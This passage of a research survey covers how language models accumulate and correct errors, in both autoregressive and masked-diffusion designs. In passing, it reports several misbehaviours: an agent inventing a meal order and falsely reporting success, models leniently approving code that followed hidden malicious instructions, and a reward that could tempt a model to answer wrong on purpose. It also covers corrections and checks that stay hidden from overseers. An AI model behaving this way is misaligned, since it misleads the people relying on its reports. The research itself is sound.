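For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, so the system has about a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Without voting, the chance would be effectively zero. The real system finished with no errors.

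This result disproves the idea that small error rates prevent every system built from autoregressive models from completing very long tasks. It is weaker evidence about a single long text. Voting worked because the researchers could split the puzzle into tiny steps, supply the method in advance and start each call afresh. An essay can't be divided that way, and its author can't choose each sentence by counting identical answers.

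### Hallucination snowballing

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), examined the harm that a first error does. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. They put the questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, then the leading models.

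GPT-4 began its answer with "yes" or "no" in 96% of cases, and ChatGPT did so in 98%. These answers were often wrong, and the models then made false claims to support them. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. Zhang and colleagues then asked about each false claim in a new session, such as whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Zhang and colleagues called this pattern hallucination snowballing, in which a model makes further mistakes to stay consistent with an earlier one, though it would otherwise have avoided them.

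The models' scores on the original questions (40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4) are a poor measure of their general ability. The right answer was the same throughout each set, so a model biased toward the other answer would get nearly every question wrong. A bias toward "no" could also explain part of the recognition rates, because "no" was nearly always the right reply to the follow-up questions.

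Zhang and colleagues attributed the errors to the first word of the answer. A model can't test whether a large number is prime in a single pass of the network, so an opening "yes" or "no" is partly a guess, and the explanation then has to agree with it. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions produced results that support this account. The models got every senator question right, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But snowballing could still begin inside the reasoning. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers included a false claim that it could recognise as false when shown the claim separately.

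Besides a preference for consistency, another possible explanation is that a model detects that the text so far is wrong and continues it as the kind of text that contains errors. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests this to explain why models often get the last digit of a result wrong, but do better when given the correct earlier digits. The earlier digits shouldn't matter, because the last digit of a sum or product depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added or multiplied. Sinha and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results, which is that a model trained to predict likely continuations will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. If this is right, recognising an error can make a model more likely to make another.

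*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) also provides evidence from longer answers. It split answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters into separate factual claims. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous one was unsupported, and this ratio rose with model size to 2.85. Some of the effect comes from topics the model knows little about, where all its claims tend to be unsupported. Among answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio ranged only from 1.08 to 1.71.

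This doesn't necessarily mean that errors do more harm in larger models. The ratio also rises if a model makes fewer errors after supported claims, as a better model should. The comparison also shows only that unsupported claims occur together, whereas Sinha and colleagues inserted the errors themselves and could measure the effects.

### Frozen tokens in masked diffusion

LeCun's formula applies to any procedure that permanently fixes n tokens, whatever order it writes them in. Basic masked diffusion is one such procedure. *NAVIRA* (Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues, 2026) explains that Dream, like LLaDA, keeps each token once it is placed.

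Guo and Tan conclude that diffusion changes the form of snowballing but doesn't eliminate it. The network processes the text in both directions, so it can often detect that an early token doesn't fit, but it cannot replace that token. ChatGPT and GPT-4 similarly could not replace their first "yes" or "no", although they could have added a correction afterwards.

A frozen error can also distort the text before it, which cannot happen in autoregressive generation, where a wrong word affects only the words after it. In masked diffusion, the program may freeze a wrong word in the middle of the answer while most of the text before it is still blank, and the model then has to write a beginning that leads up to it. Guo and Tan saw this happen when a number or programming keyword appeared early in generation but late in the answer. The model switched from the question to a mathematics problem or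 a coding tutorial, apparently to fit the stray token.

They call this context intrusion, and describe two other failures. In premature termination, parts of the text written separately don't fit together and the answer breaks off. In incomplete denoising, the answer collapses into fragments and empty symbols. The researchers labelled 200 hallucinated outputs, some of which showed more than one failure:

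| Failure | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Context intrusion | 38% | 58% |
| Incomplete denoising | 60% | 44% |
| Premature termination | 18% | 13% |

Context intrusion was more common in Dream, which departs further from left-to-right order. That fits the explanation, but Guo and Tan inferred the causes from reading outputs and did not test them by planting or removing stray tokens. Their percentages are shares of bad outputs, not of all outputs. These failures may also be rarer in normal use, because the models had to fill 1,024 positions at once, which their training had not prepared them for.

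### Errors from parallel sampling

Committing several tokens in one step can produce mismatches even when the network is perfectly trained. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely to fill two open positions, the network correctly gives "New" and "Los" 50% each at the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each at the second. Drawing the two tokens independently then produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

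The network outputs marginal probabilities, which describe each position on its own, but sampling a pair of tokens correctly requires their joint probability. Taking the most likely token at each position doesn't solve the problem. If "New York" has a probability of 40%, and "San Diego" and "San Jose" have 30% each, the most likely first word is "San", at 60%, and the most likely second word is "York", at 40%. The program then writes "San York", which has a probability of zero.

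*Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* gives a milder example with 100 sequences: 34 begin with AB, 21 with AB′, 35 with A′B and 10 with A′B′. A is more likely than A′ (55 to 45) and B is more likely than B′ (69 to 31), so the program picks AB even though A′B is the most common pair. An autoregressive model that always took the most likely token would also pick AB, since it would start with A. But it would never write "San York", because it would choose the second word based on the first.

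Information theory has a measure for this loss, called total correlation. For k positions filled in one step,

$$\text{TC} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_k)$$

where H is entropy. It is zero when the positions are independent, and grows as they constrain each other. In the "New York" and "Los Angeles" example, each position has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does the pair, because there are only two real options. The total correlation is therefore 0.69.

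DiffusionGemma's entropy limit of 0.1 per pass also limits the total correlation among the positions accepted together, which is the sum of their individual entropies minus their joint entropy. The joint entropy is at least as large as the highest individual entropy, so the total correlation can't exceed the sum of the other entropies. That sum is at most 0.1, because only the last and most uncertain position that the sampler accepts can take the total over the limit. This guarantee assumes that the network's marginal probabilities are right, and smaller mismatches can still get through.

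In basic masked diffusion, the program can't change a token after committing it, so a mismatch such as "New Angeles" stays in the text. The model then makes its later predictions as if "New Angeles" were a real place. Fomenko and colleagues describe how such local errors spread to later predictions.

### When a different order helps

If a model commits one token at a time, no order is worse than another in principle, because the chain rule holds for every order. In practice, some predictions are much harder to learn than others, and a model that allows any order has to learn many more predictions. A left-to-right model of a 10-token text has to make 10 kinds of prediction, one for each prefix. A masked model may have to predict any of the 10 tokens from any subset of the other nine, which makes 10 × 2^9, or 5,120, kinds of prediction.

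A model that can generate in any order can start with the easiest part. In a Sudoku puzzle, the first empty cell may have several candidates, while a cell near the bottom has only one. Filling in the certain cell first may leave a neighbouring cell with only one candidate, and so on through the grid. A left-to-right model has to start with the first empty cell, so it needs to have worked out enough of the puzzle internally to get that cell right.

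*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared masked diffusion models with autoregressive ones on three artificial tasks. The masked diffusion models did better on Sudoku, where the autoregressive models failed. But they couldn't reliably learn to infer a linear rule from a series of examples in the prompt, a task with a natural left-to-right structure.

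The third task was to find a path through a star-shaped network, in which several routes lead out from a centre and the model has to write the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because all the routes look alike from the centre. The easiest way to choose one is to trace back from the goal, and each later step then follows from the one before. Left-to-right training always supplies the correct earlier steps, so a model can learn to follow a route without learning to choose one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes this failure to learn to plan from compounding errors, in which a model fails to carry out a plan while writing. Masked diffusion had an advantage on this task, but its training was erratic.

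Wang and colleagues also built two models that mix autoregression and diffusion. Jigsaw picks the block it has the highest confidence in and writes it from left to right. It learned the linear rule as steadily as an autoregressive model and remained strong on Sudoku. Scatter writes all the blocks at once, each from left to right, and kept diffusion's advantage in path-finding. These results suggest that choosing the order freely helps most between blocks, while the words within a block are easier to learn in sequence.

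Ordinary text is closer to the linear task than to Sudoku, since most words depend heavily on the ones just before them. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* argues that left to right is probably still the most reliable order for a masked diffusion model. DiffusionGemma scores higher in mathematics when it writes one token at a time, which is consistent with that argument, although its answers are also longer in that mode.

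## Correcting a mistake by writing more

An autoregressive model can't erase a wrong sentence, but it can correct it in a later one, as Gemma 4 did below its answer of −1. The model has to detect that something is wrong, find the step where the error began, and repair it. The text that follows then has to build on the correction, even though the network still reads the error in its context.

Outside feedback can help a model correct a mistake. A failed software test shows that the model's program is wrong, and a teacher's mark in the margin also shows where the mistake is. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "intrinsic self-correction" for the harder case, in which the model has no such feedback.

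### Finding errors and fixing them

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning on five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of five models, located the mistake or correctly said there was none only 53% of the time. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were, so the mistakes weren't obscure. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was and sent it back to that step, its accuracy rose on all five tasks.

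Checking more often didn't solve the problem. Models that judged every step separately raised more false alarms on chains without mistakes, probably because each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. These models are old, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still had difficulty locating the first wrong step, even with a correct solution to compare against.

Agents, which act through software tools over many steps, also often miss errors. In the e-commerce tests of *RITE* (2026), models detected only 21% to 34% of silent errors, where a tool returns wrong data without warning. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes an agent running on Kimi-K3 that had to reorder a user's usual meal. It never looked at past orders, made up a plausible meal, and reported success 40 steps after its first mistake. A weaker model, ReRail, took over from the same record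 at the point of the mistake, without a hint, and recovered. This is a single case, but it suggests that the record contained enough information to find the error.

### Asking a model to check its answer

Huang and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again using the review. They tested this on school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA). In a second version, they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model answered correctly. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

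| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Reviews stopped by answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Earlier studies had reported large gains because they used the answer key to make the model reconsider only its wrong answers. This cannot lower the score, and on multiple-choice questions even replacing wrong answers with random guesses would help.

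The reason for the losses is partly arithmetic. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that a review fixes and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy after the review is

$$A' = A + (1-A)f - Ab$$

so a review helps only if f/b is greater than A/(1 − A). GPT-4 started with 95.5% in mathematics, or about 21 right answers for every wrong one. A review would have had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it broke right ones. The wording of the request matters too. After one review, Llama-2 scored between 43.5% and 58.0% in mathematics depending on the prompt, though all of these were below its original 62.0%.

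Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training can change this. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each mathematics problem. Between attempts, they told it that there might be an error, without revealing whether there was one.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
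|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation mostly taught the model to leave its first answer alone. Corrections that it had learned from a fixed set of mistakes also transferred poorly to the mistakes it made after training. Their method, SCoRe, therefore uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. In the first stage, the model learns to improve its second attempt while a penalty keeps its first attempt close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

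$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1.

The last two columns of the table are shares of all problems. If we instead use shares of the relevant first attempts, SCoRe raised f, the share of wrong answers that the model corrected, from about 10% to 14.5%, and cut b, the share of correct answers that it made wrong, from 30% to 2%. So the model became somewhat better at fixing errors and much better at leaving correct answers alone. The gain between attempts was larger in programming, where accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

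The bonus could also encourage a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total reward of 1 + α, while two right answers earn 2, so the correction earns more when α is above 1. The model doesn't seem to have learned to do this, since its first attempts also improved, but developers who reward visible corrections should check for it.

### How often reasoning models change their answers

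Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Their reasoning often contains phrases such as "wait, let me check that", which look like self-correction within a single answer.

When a reasoning model rechecks its answer, it usually keeps it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They marked every place where the reasoning reached a possible answer and compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the later passages ended with the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

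This method misses any error that a model catches before its first candidate answer, so it underestimates overall self-correction. But it does show that rechecking a finished answer rarely helped these models.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy at any point in the reasoning. They found them in 6.3% of more than a million traces, mostly from small models that they had trained themselves. In their main model, 2.6% of traces with a change reached the right answer, compared with 16.4% of the others. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because most of the changes came from a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved either way. In mathematics alone the figures were 14% and 33%, and the gap shrank to about 8 points when they compared attempts at the same problem. Even that doesn't prove that changing strategy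 does harm, since a model may do it mainly when an attempt is already going badly.

They also prompted the model to reconsider every mathematics answer, which raised accuracy from 32% to 41%. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' result, but the formula above explains much of the difference. By their counts, reconsidering fixed about 23% of the wrong answers and broke about 23% of the right ones. Accuracy rose only because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model with 90% accuracy would fall to about 72%.

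Estimates of how often models backtrack depend heavily on how backtracking is defined. The rules in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) count words such as "however" as backtracking in mathematics but exclude small arithmetic corrections. For DeepSeek-R1, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report rates from zero to about 5% in different analyses. *AhaPro* (2026) reports that a model sometimes reaches a better line of reasoning and then abandons it, which final scores don't show.

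### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, a model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appeared in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when the statement began the model's own reply.

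Tsui measured the gap as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's text and 20% of those in its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

These errors were planted, so the average doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could have caught those errors in their own output, but may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

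The blind spot seems to come more from training data than from writing left to right. In typical collections of example answers, the median text contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while in two large collections written by reasoning models the median text contains 30 and 170 of them. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, though they also write from left to right. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%.

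Every test item contained an error, however, so "Wait" was always good advice. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested the effect of doubt after both errors and correct steps. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after each step. They didn't express doubt at the right moments, as their average confidence at the first error was still between 95% and 99.9%. But they could act on doubt when it was inserted. Theron replaced the stated confidence with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. After errors, the models corrected 4 to 23 percentage points more of their mistakes with the 10% figure than with the 95% figure. After correct steps, the 10% figure reduced the share of problems solved by up to 23 points.

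Newer work suggests that a model's judgment of a text depends more on where the text appears in the conversation than on a statement about who wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions. The models were more lenient when the action appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this made them five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself produce the effect, and longer reasoning did not reliably remove it. So training for reasoning may close Tsui's gap in mathematics without making a model judge its own actions strictly.

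*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) also changed only the stated author. Models rated an answer 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to them, but all 34 model versions in the matched test corrected every wrong answer under either label. The perfect scores mean that the test was too easy to reveal a difference in correction. As a remedy, *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its work in a fresh session, where the work looks like someone else's.

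### Left-to-right models that can delete

Generating text only by appending is a design choice, and developers can give an autoregressive model a token that deletes. *SequenceMatch* (2023) adds a backspace token and explains why deleting from the end is the edit that takes the least computation. The results cached for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so removing the last 20 tokens leaves the rest of the cache valid. Changing the 400th token of 1,000 would mean recomputing the results for every token after it.

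Later designs delete larger pieces. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), a model that has begun an unsafe answer can start again once by writing a reset token. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) has the model mark the harmful passage and replace only that part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) uses one token to name the type of violation and another to give the number of tokens to remove. For reasoning problems, *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trains a model to recognise a wrong step and return to the one before, repeatedly if necessary.

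The model still has to notice an error before it can delete it. If the program removes the error from the context, the error can no longer mislead the model, but the model also loses the evidence that it has already tried that approach. The reset design preserves this evidence by keeping the discarded text in the model's context and removing it only from the user's copy. An overseer with the full log can then read the abandoned answer, but the user can't tell that it existed.

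### What the written record leaves out

When a model corrects itself by writing more, the text contains both the error and the retraction, and often what led to the change. This makes the text more useful for oversight, provided that the model writes down its corrections and the ones it writes are genuine.

Models sometimes recover from an error without writing a correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four models. In one case, the reasoning concluded that the answer was $20, but the model gave the correct final answer, $18. The three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family made silent corrections like this in 55% to 78% of their answers to school mathematics problems, and open corrections in fewer than 6%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, corrected itself openly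 in 43% of cases and silently in 20%.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that Gemma-2-9B followed a planted error to a wrong answer in only 4% of cases on school mathematics, but in 41% on harder reasoning tasks. When it recovered on school mathematics, it usually didn't mention the error. However, silent and open correction are hard to tell apart. Between 4% and 89% of the recoveries counted as silent, depending on the instructions to the AI grader.

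Silent corrections seem much rarer when the error is the model's own. When no errors were planted, Phan and colleagues found a right answer after wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of cases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search that found silent corrections only where the model had probably memorised the question. Errors from outside, such as those introduced by a faulty tool or an edited document, are therefore the larger risk.

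A model can also write a check that doesn't affect its answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered the numbers in earlier reasoning steps but left a correct self-verification step in place. Sometimes the model used the check to recover, and sometimes it ignored it and gave a wrong answer. They scored each step by how much altering it changed the model's confidence in its original answer, with the earlier steps either intact or altered. More than 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote on mathematics problems had almost no effect. Most low-scoring steps were ordinary calculations, but some were self-verification. A phrase like "let me check" is therefore weak evidence that a check influenced the answer.

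Even a real retraction may not reach the user, because reasoning models write their answer separately from their reasoning. Developers can also decide how visible a correction should be. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), a tiny model on the user's device starts a reply and a larger one continues it. If the opening is wrong, the larger model can begin with the word "Correction", steer away from the mistake in a bridging sentence of at most twelve words, or turn the mistake into a joke. All three leave the wrong opening on the screen, but only the first clearly marks it as wrong.

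A model that reasons without words leaves even less text to read. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that works through a series of internal states before it answers. In 32% of cases, one answer led for at least three steps before another replaced it, and the model was more accurate in these cases than in the rest. The researchers could see these switches only by reading out the leading answer at every step.

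## Correcting a mistake by replacing words

A left-to-right model has to write its corrections after its mistakes. A model that refines a draft could instead replace the wrong words, and the reader would never see them. Nor would an overseer, unless someone kept the drafts. Basic masked diffusion models never make such replacements, even though the network reads the whole draft on every pass. Developers have tried several ways of adding this ability.

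### Why seeing the whole draft is not enough

The rule that freezes filled positions is easy to remove. The harder problem is that the network hasn't learned to judge the words in them. Its training loss ignores filled positions, and every word it is given during training is correct, so training hasn't made its output probabilities at those positions meaningful.

Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, fine-tuned LLaDA in the ordinary way and let the sampler overwrite filled tokens with the network's latest predictions. The model still failed to correct its errors. Yao (2026), in *Remask, Don't Replace*, instead remasked any filled token to which the network now gave a probability below 70%. On school mathematics (GSM8K), LLaDA's score went from 73.3% to 73.4% and Dream's from 79.5% to 79.2%. Three models with some training in correction all improved under the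 same rule.

An ordinary masked model has one sound way to check a token, which is to mask it and see what probability the network assigns it given all the other tokens. But this takes a separate pass for each token, so checking a 256-token draft once would take 256 passes. A practical method needs a way to find suspect tokens with less computation, as well as a way to replace them.

### Finding the suspect tokens

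ReMDM, a method from 2025, remasks every filled token with a small probability at each step, without checking for errors. The model then fills the gaps again with more context around them. The method needs no training, so it works with any masked model, but most of the tokens it removes are right. If 5 tokens in 100 are wrong and the sampler remasks 10% at random, it removes on average 0.5 wrong tokens and 9.5 right ones.

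Repetition can make up for this, but it takes more computation. Yao tested random remasking on LLaDA2.1-mini, a diffusion model with 16 billion parameters. The model solved 86.6% of the GSM8K problems without correction, and 91.3% with a 10% chance of remasking at each step and up to eight remaskings per position. But remasking raised the number of network passes per token from 0.28 to 2.88. An autoregressive model needs only one, so the diffusion model lost the speed advantage that makes diffusion attractive.

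Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Settle Too Early*, trained a detector instead. Their model, RemeDi, is LLaDA with an extra stack of layers that gives every position a confidence score. At each step, the sampler keeps the highest-scoring positions and masks the rest, including any filled tokens whose scores have dropped too low. The number it keeps grows steadily, so the text is complete by the last step. In one example, RemeDi wrote "making" before it had filled in the object, "tests and estimators". It then remasked the verb and replaced it with "developing".

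To train the detector, they masked part of each text and replaced up to a tenth of the remaining tokens with random ones. The target score was 1 for an original token, 0 for a replaced one, and, for a masked position, the probability that the network assigned to the right token. A later stage of reinforcement learning rewarded good final answers.

RemeDi scores 89.1% on GSM8K, compared with 78.3% for LLaDA, but the two models also differ in a good deal of training besides remasking. When Huang and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same data with and without remasking, remasking added only 0.5 points on GSM8K and 2.6 on a harder mathematics test. RemeDi remasked more on harder problems, about 14 tokens per block of 32 at the hardest level compared with 9 at the easiest. It still solved only 19% of the hardest problems, so frequent remasking is a sign of difficulty more than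 of successful correction.

PRISM, another method from 2025, adds a small output layer to an existing masked model. This layer learns to predict the result of the slow check described above, which is the probability that a token is right given the rest of the draft with that token masked. In training, a token counts as right if it matches the original text. The model can then score every token in a single pass, and the sampler remasks the tokens with the lowest scores.

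Schiff and colleagues compared these methods on free text generation using MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human ones, with a maximum score of 1. With 1,024 steps, an ordinary masked model scored 0.04, ReMDM 0.40 and PRISM 0.53. PRISM's texts were less varied than human ones.

Fomenko and colleagues suggest a reason for the lack of variety. An unusual word can get a low score even if it is right, and PRISM tends to pick the same low-scoring positions repeatedly. In their experiments with a model of 170 million parameters, choosing the positions partly at random kept the texts more varied but made them less fluent. They also found that because PRISM scores the old tokens and predicts the new ones in the same pass, the suspect tokens still influence what the model writes next. Masking the suspect tokens first and predicting in a second pass made the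 text more fluent.

### Learning to replace tokens

Developers can also train the network itself to make useful predictions at filled positions. The simplest way is to put wrong tokens as well as masks into the training texts, as in GIDD (2025). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction*, built a variant called SCDD. At noise level t, it turns an original token x into z with probabilities

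$$q(z \mid x) = \gamma_t\big(\rho_t\,x + (1-\rho_t)\,u\big) + (1-\gamma_t)\,m$$

Here m is the mask, u is a token drawn uniformly at random, γ is the chance that a position stays unmasked, and ρ is the chance that an unmasked position keeps its original token. With γ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, half the positions hold masks, 40% hold the original tokens and 10% hold random ones. As in uniform-noise diffusion, the network has to estimate whether each visible token is the original.

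Neither GIDD nor SCDD needs a separate detector. At each step, the sampler keeps or changes a filled token depending on the network's prediction for that position. GIDD sometimes masks a token again before replacing it, while SCDD always replaces it directly, which saves a step.

Wang and colleagues compared small models, about the size of GPT-2, by generative perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model (lower is better). With only 32 steps, ordinary masked diffusion scored 170, the better of two versions of ReMDM 166, GIDD 82 and SCDD 75. The advantage over masked diffusion was smaller with 1,024 steps, which makes sense because a model that commits fewer tokens at once produces fewer mismatches. But training on random tokens made the models worse at predicting real text, and they did worse than the mask-only model on five of seven common-sense tests.

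The training noise also determines when a model makes its corrections. In one experiment, when random tokens were most common in lightly damaged training texts, the model made most of its corrections in the last 100 of 512 steps. When random tokens were most common in heavily damaged texts, it made nearly 40% of its corrections in the first 200 steps.

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, trained much larger models, with up to 100 billion parameters, on masks and random tokens. Their sampler finds the likeliest token at each position and applies two rules:

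- If the position is masked, it fills in that token when its probability is above a threshold τ_mask.
- If the position is filled with a different token, it overwrites it when the new token's probability is above a threshold τ_edit.

LLaDA2.1 uses editing mainly for speed. If the model can fix a bad guess later, the sampler can accept less certain guesses. Over 33 tests, the earlier LLaDA2.0 averaged 72.4 points and wrote 3.1 tokens per pass. LLaDA2.1 averaged 72.3 points at 5.9 tokens per pass in its fast mode, and 73.5 points at 3.6 tokens per pass in its careful mode. It also went through a new stage of reinforcement learning, so editing may not account for the whole improvement. An optional setting lets LLaDA2.1 edit finished blocks in light of later ones, which DiffusionGemma can't do. This raised scores further but made the model somewhat slower.

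Random tokens are a poor imitation of a model's real mistakes, though. A random word usually looks out of place, whereas a model's own errors tend to fit the words around them. Schiff and colleagues therefore trained their model, ProSeCo, on its own mistakes. Each training step has two passes:

1. The network predicts the masked tokens of a damaged text as usual. The program takes the likeliest token at every position, which gives a complete draft y that contains the model's errors.
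2. The network reads y and tries to recover the original text x at every position.

The loss adds the two parts together, with a weight w that depends on the noise level:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\; w_t\left[\sum_{i\,\text{masked}} \log p(x_i \mid x^t) + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid y)\right]$$

ProSeCo alternates between filling masks and correcting during generation. In a correction pass, it predicts every position of a complete draft again and overwrites the tokens it had already filled. The table compares versions of LLaDA fine-tuned on the same data. HumanEval and MBPP test programming, and GSM8K and MATH test mathematics.

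| Training and sampling | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks only | 58.5 | 56.9 | 88.9 | 46.6 |
| Masks only, with ReMDM | 56.1 | 50.0 | 88.5 | 46.2 |
| Masks and random tokens | 64.0 | 56.9 | 89.0 | 48.5 |
| ProSeCo, without correction passes | 69.5 | 57.4 | 91.4 | 52.0 |
| ProSeCo, with correction passes | 72.6 | 69.3 | 92.2 | 55.1 |

On three of the four tests, ProSeCo achieved most of its gain before making any corrections. On the fourth, MBPP, most of the gain came from the correction passes. ProSeCo's training takes twice as many passes as ordinary training, but a model given twice the ordinary training still scored lower. Schiff and colleagues suggest that training on flawed drafts makes a model less easily misled by errors in its context. So when a correction method raises a benchmark score, the gain may not come from the corrections.

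### Overwriting a token or remasking it

Once a token looks suspect, the sampler can overwrite it immediately, as LLaDA2.1 does, or return it to a mask and decide later, as RemeDi and PRISM do. LLaDA2.1 replaces a token only when it assigns a high enough probability to an alternative. Yao's *Targeted Remasking* (2026), a companion paper, shows how this rule can leave an error in place. In the sentence "He felt very purple", LLaDA2.1-mini gave "purple" a probability of 0.00002, which is strong evidence that the word was wrong. But "purple" stayed because the most likely alternatives, "sad" at 0.12 and "happy" at 0.11, were below the editing threshold of 0.5.

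The rule can also act too early. On a question whose answer was 857, the model wrote the "8" and then, before filling in the other two digits, replaced it with a "6", to which it gave a probability of 0.64. It ended up with 657. When the sampler remasked the "8" instead, the model filled in the "5" and the "7" first and then restored the "8" with a probability of 0.94.

To measure how much the choice matters, Yao combined three ways of finding suspect tokens with both actions, all on LLaDA2.1-mini. The first is LLaDA2.1's own editing rule. The second, from a method called CORE, hides part of the context and looks for tokens that no longer seem likely. The third flags any token whose current probability is below 0.7. The table gives the percentage of 1,319 GSM8K problems solved, with passes per token in brackets. Without any correction, the model solved 86.6% at 0.28 passes per token.

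| How the sampler finds suspect tokens | Overwrite | Remask |
|---|---|---|
| A different token is likely (editing rule) | 89.5 (0.26) | 89.8 (0.27) |
| The token depends too much on part of the context (CORE) | 87.1 (0.50) | 88.9 (0.46) |
| The current token is unlikely | 89.4 (0.26) | 91.1 (0.58) |

Remasking did better in every row, by only three problems with the editing rule but by 23 when the sampler flagged unlikely tokens. Remasking unlikely tokens took more than twice as many passes as editing. The extra computation doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because editing still did worse when Yao made the sampler fill masks more cautiously or edit more often.

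The evidence for remasking is weaker than it looks in the table. On GSM8K, the best combination solved 56 problems that LLaDA2.1's own editing missed, and missed 35 that editing solved. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. But Yao also used GSM8K to choose the settings. With the same settings, remasking beat editing on 14 of 16 other tests, though by less than a point on eight of those 14.

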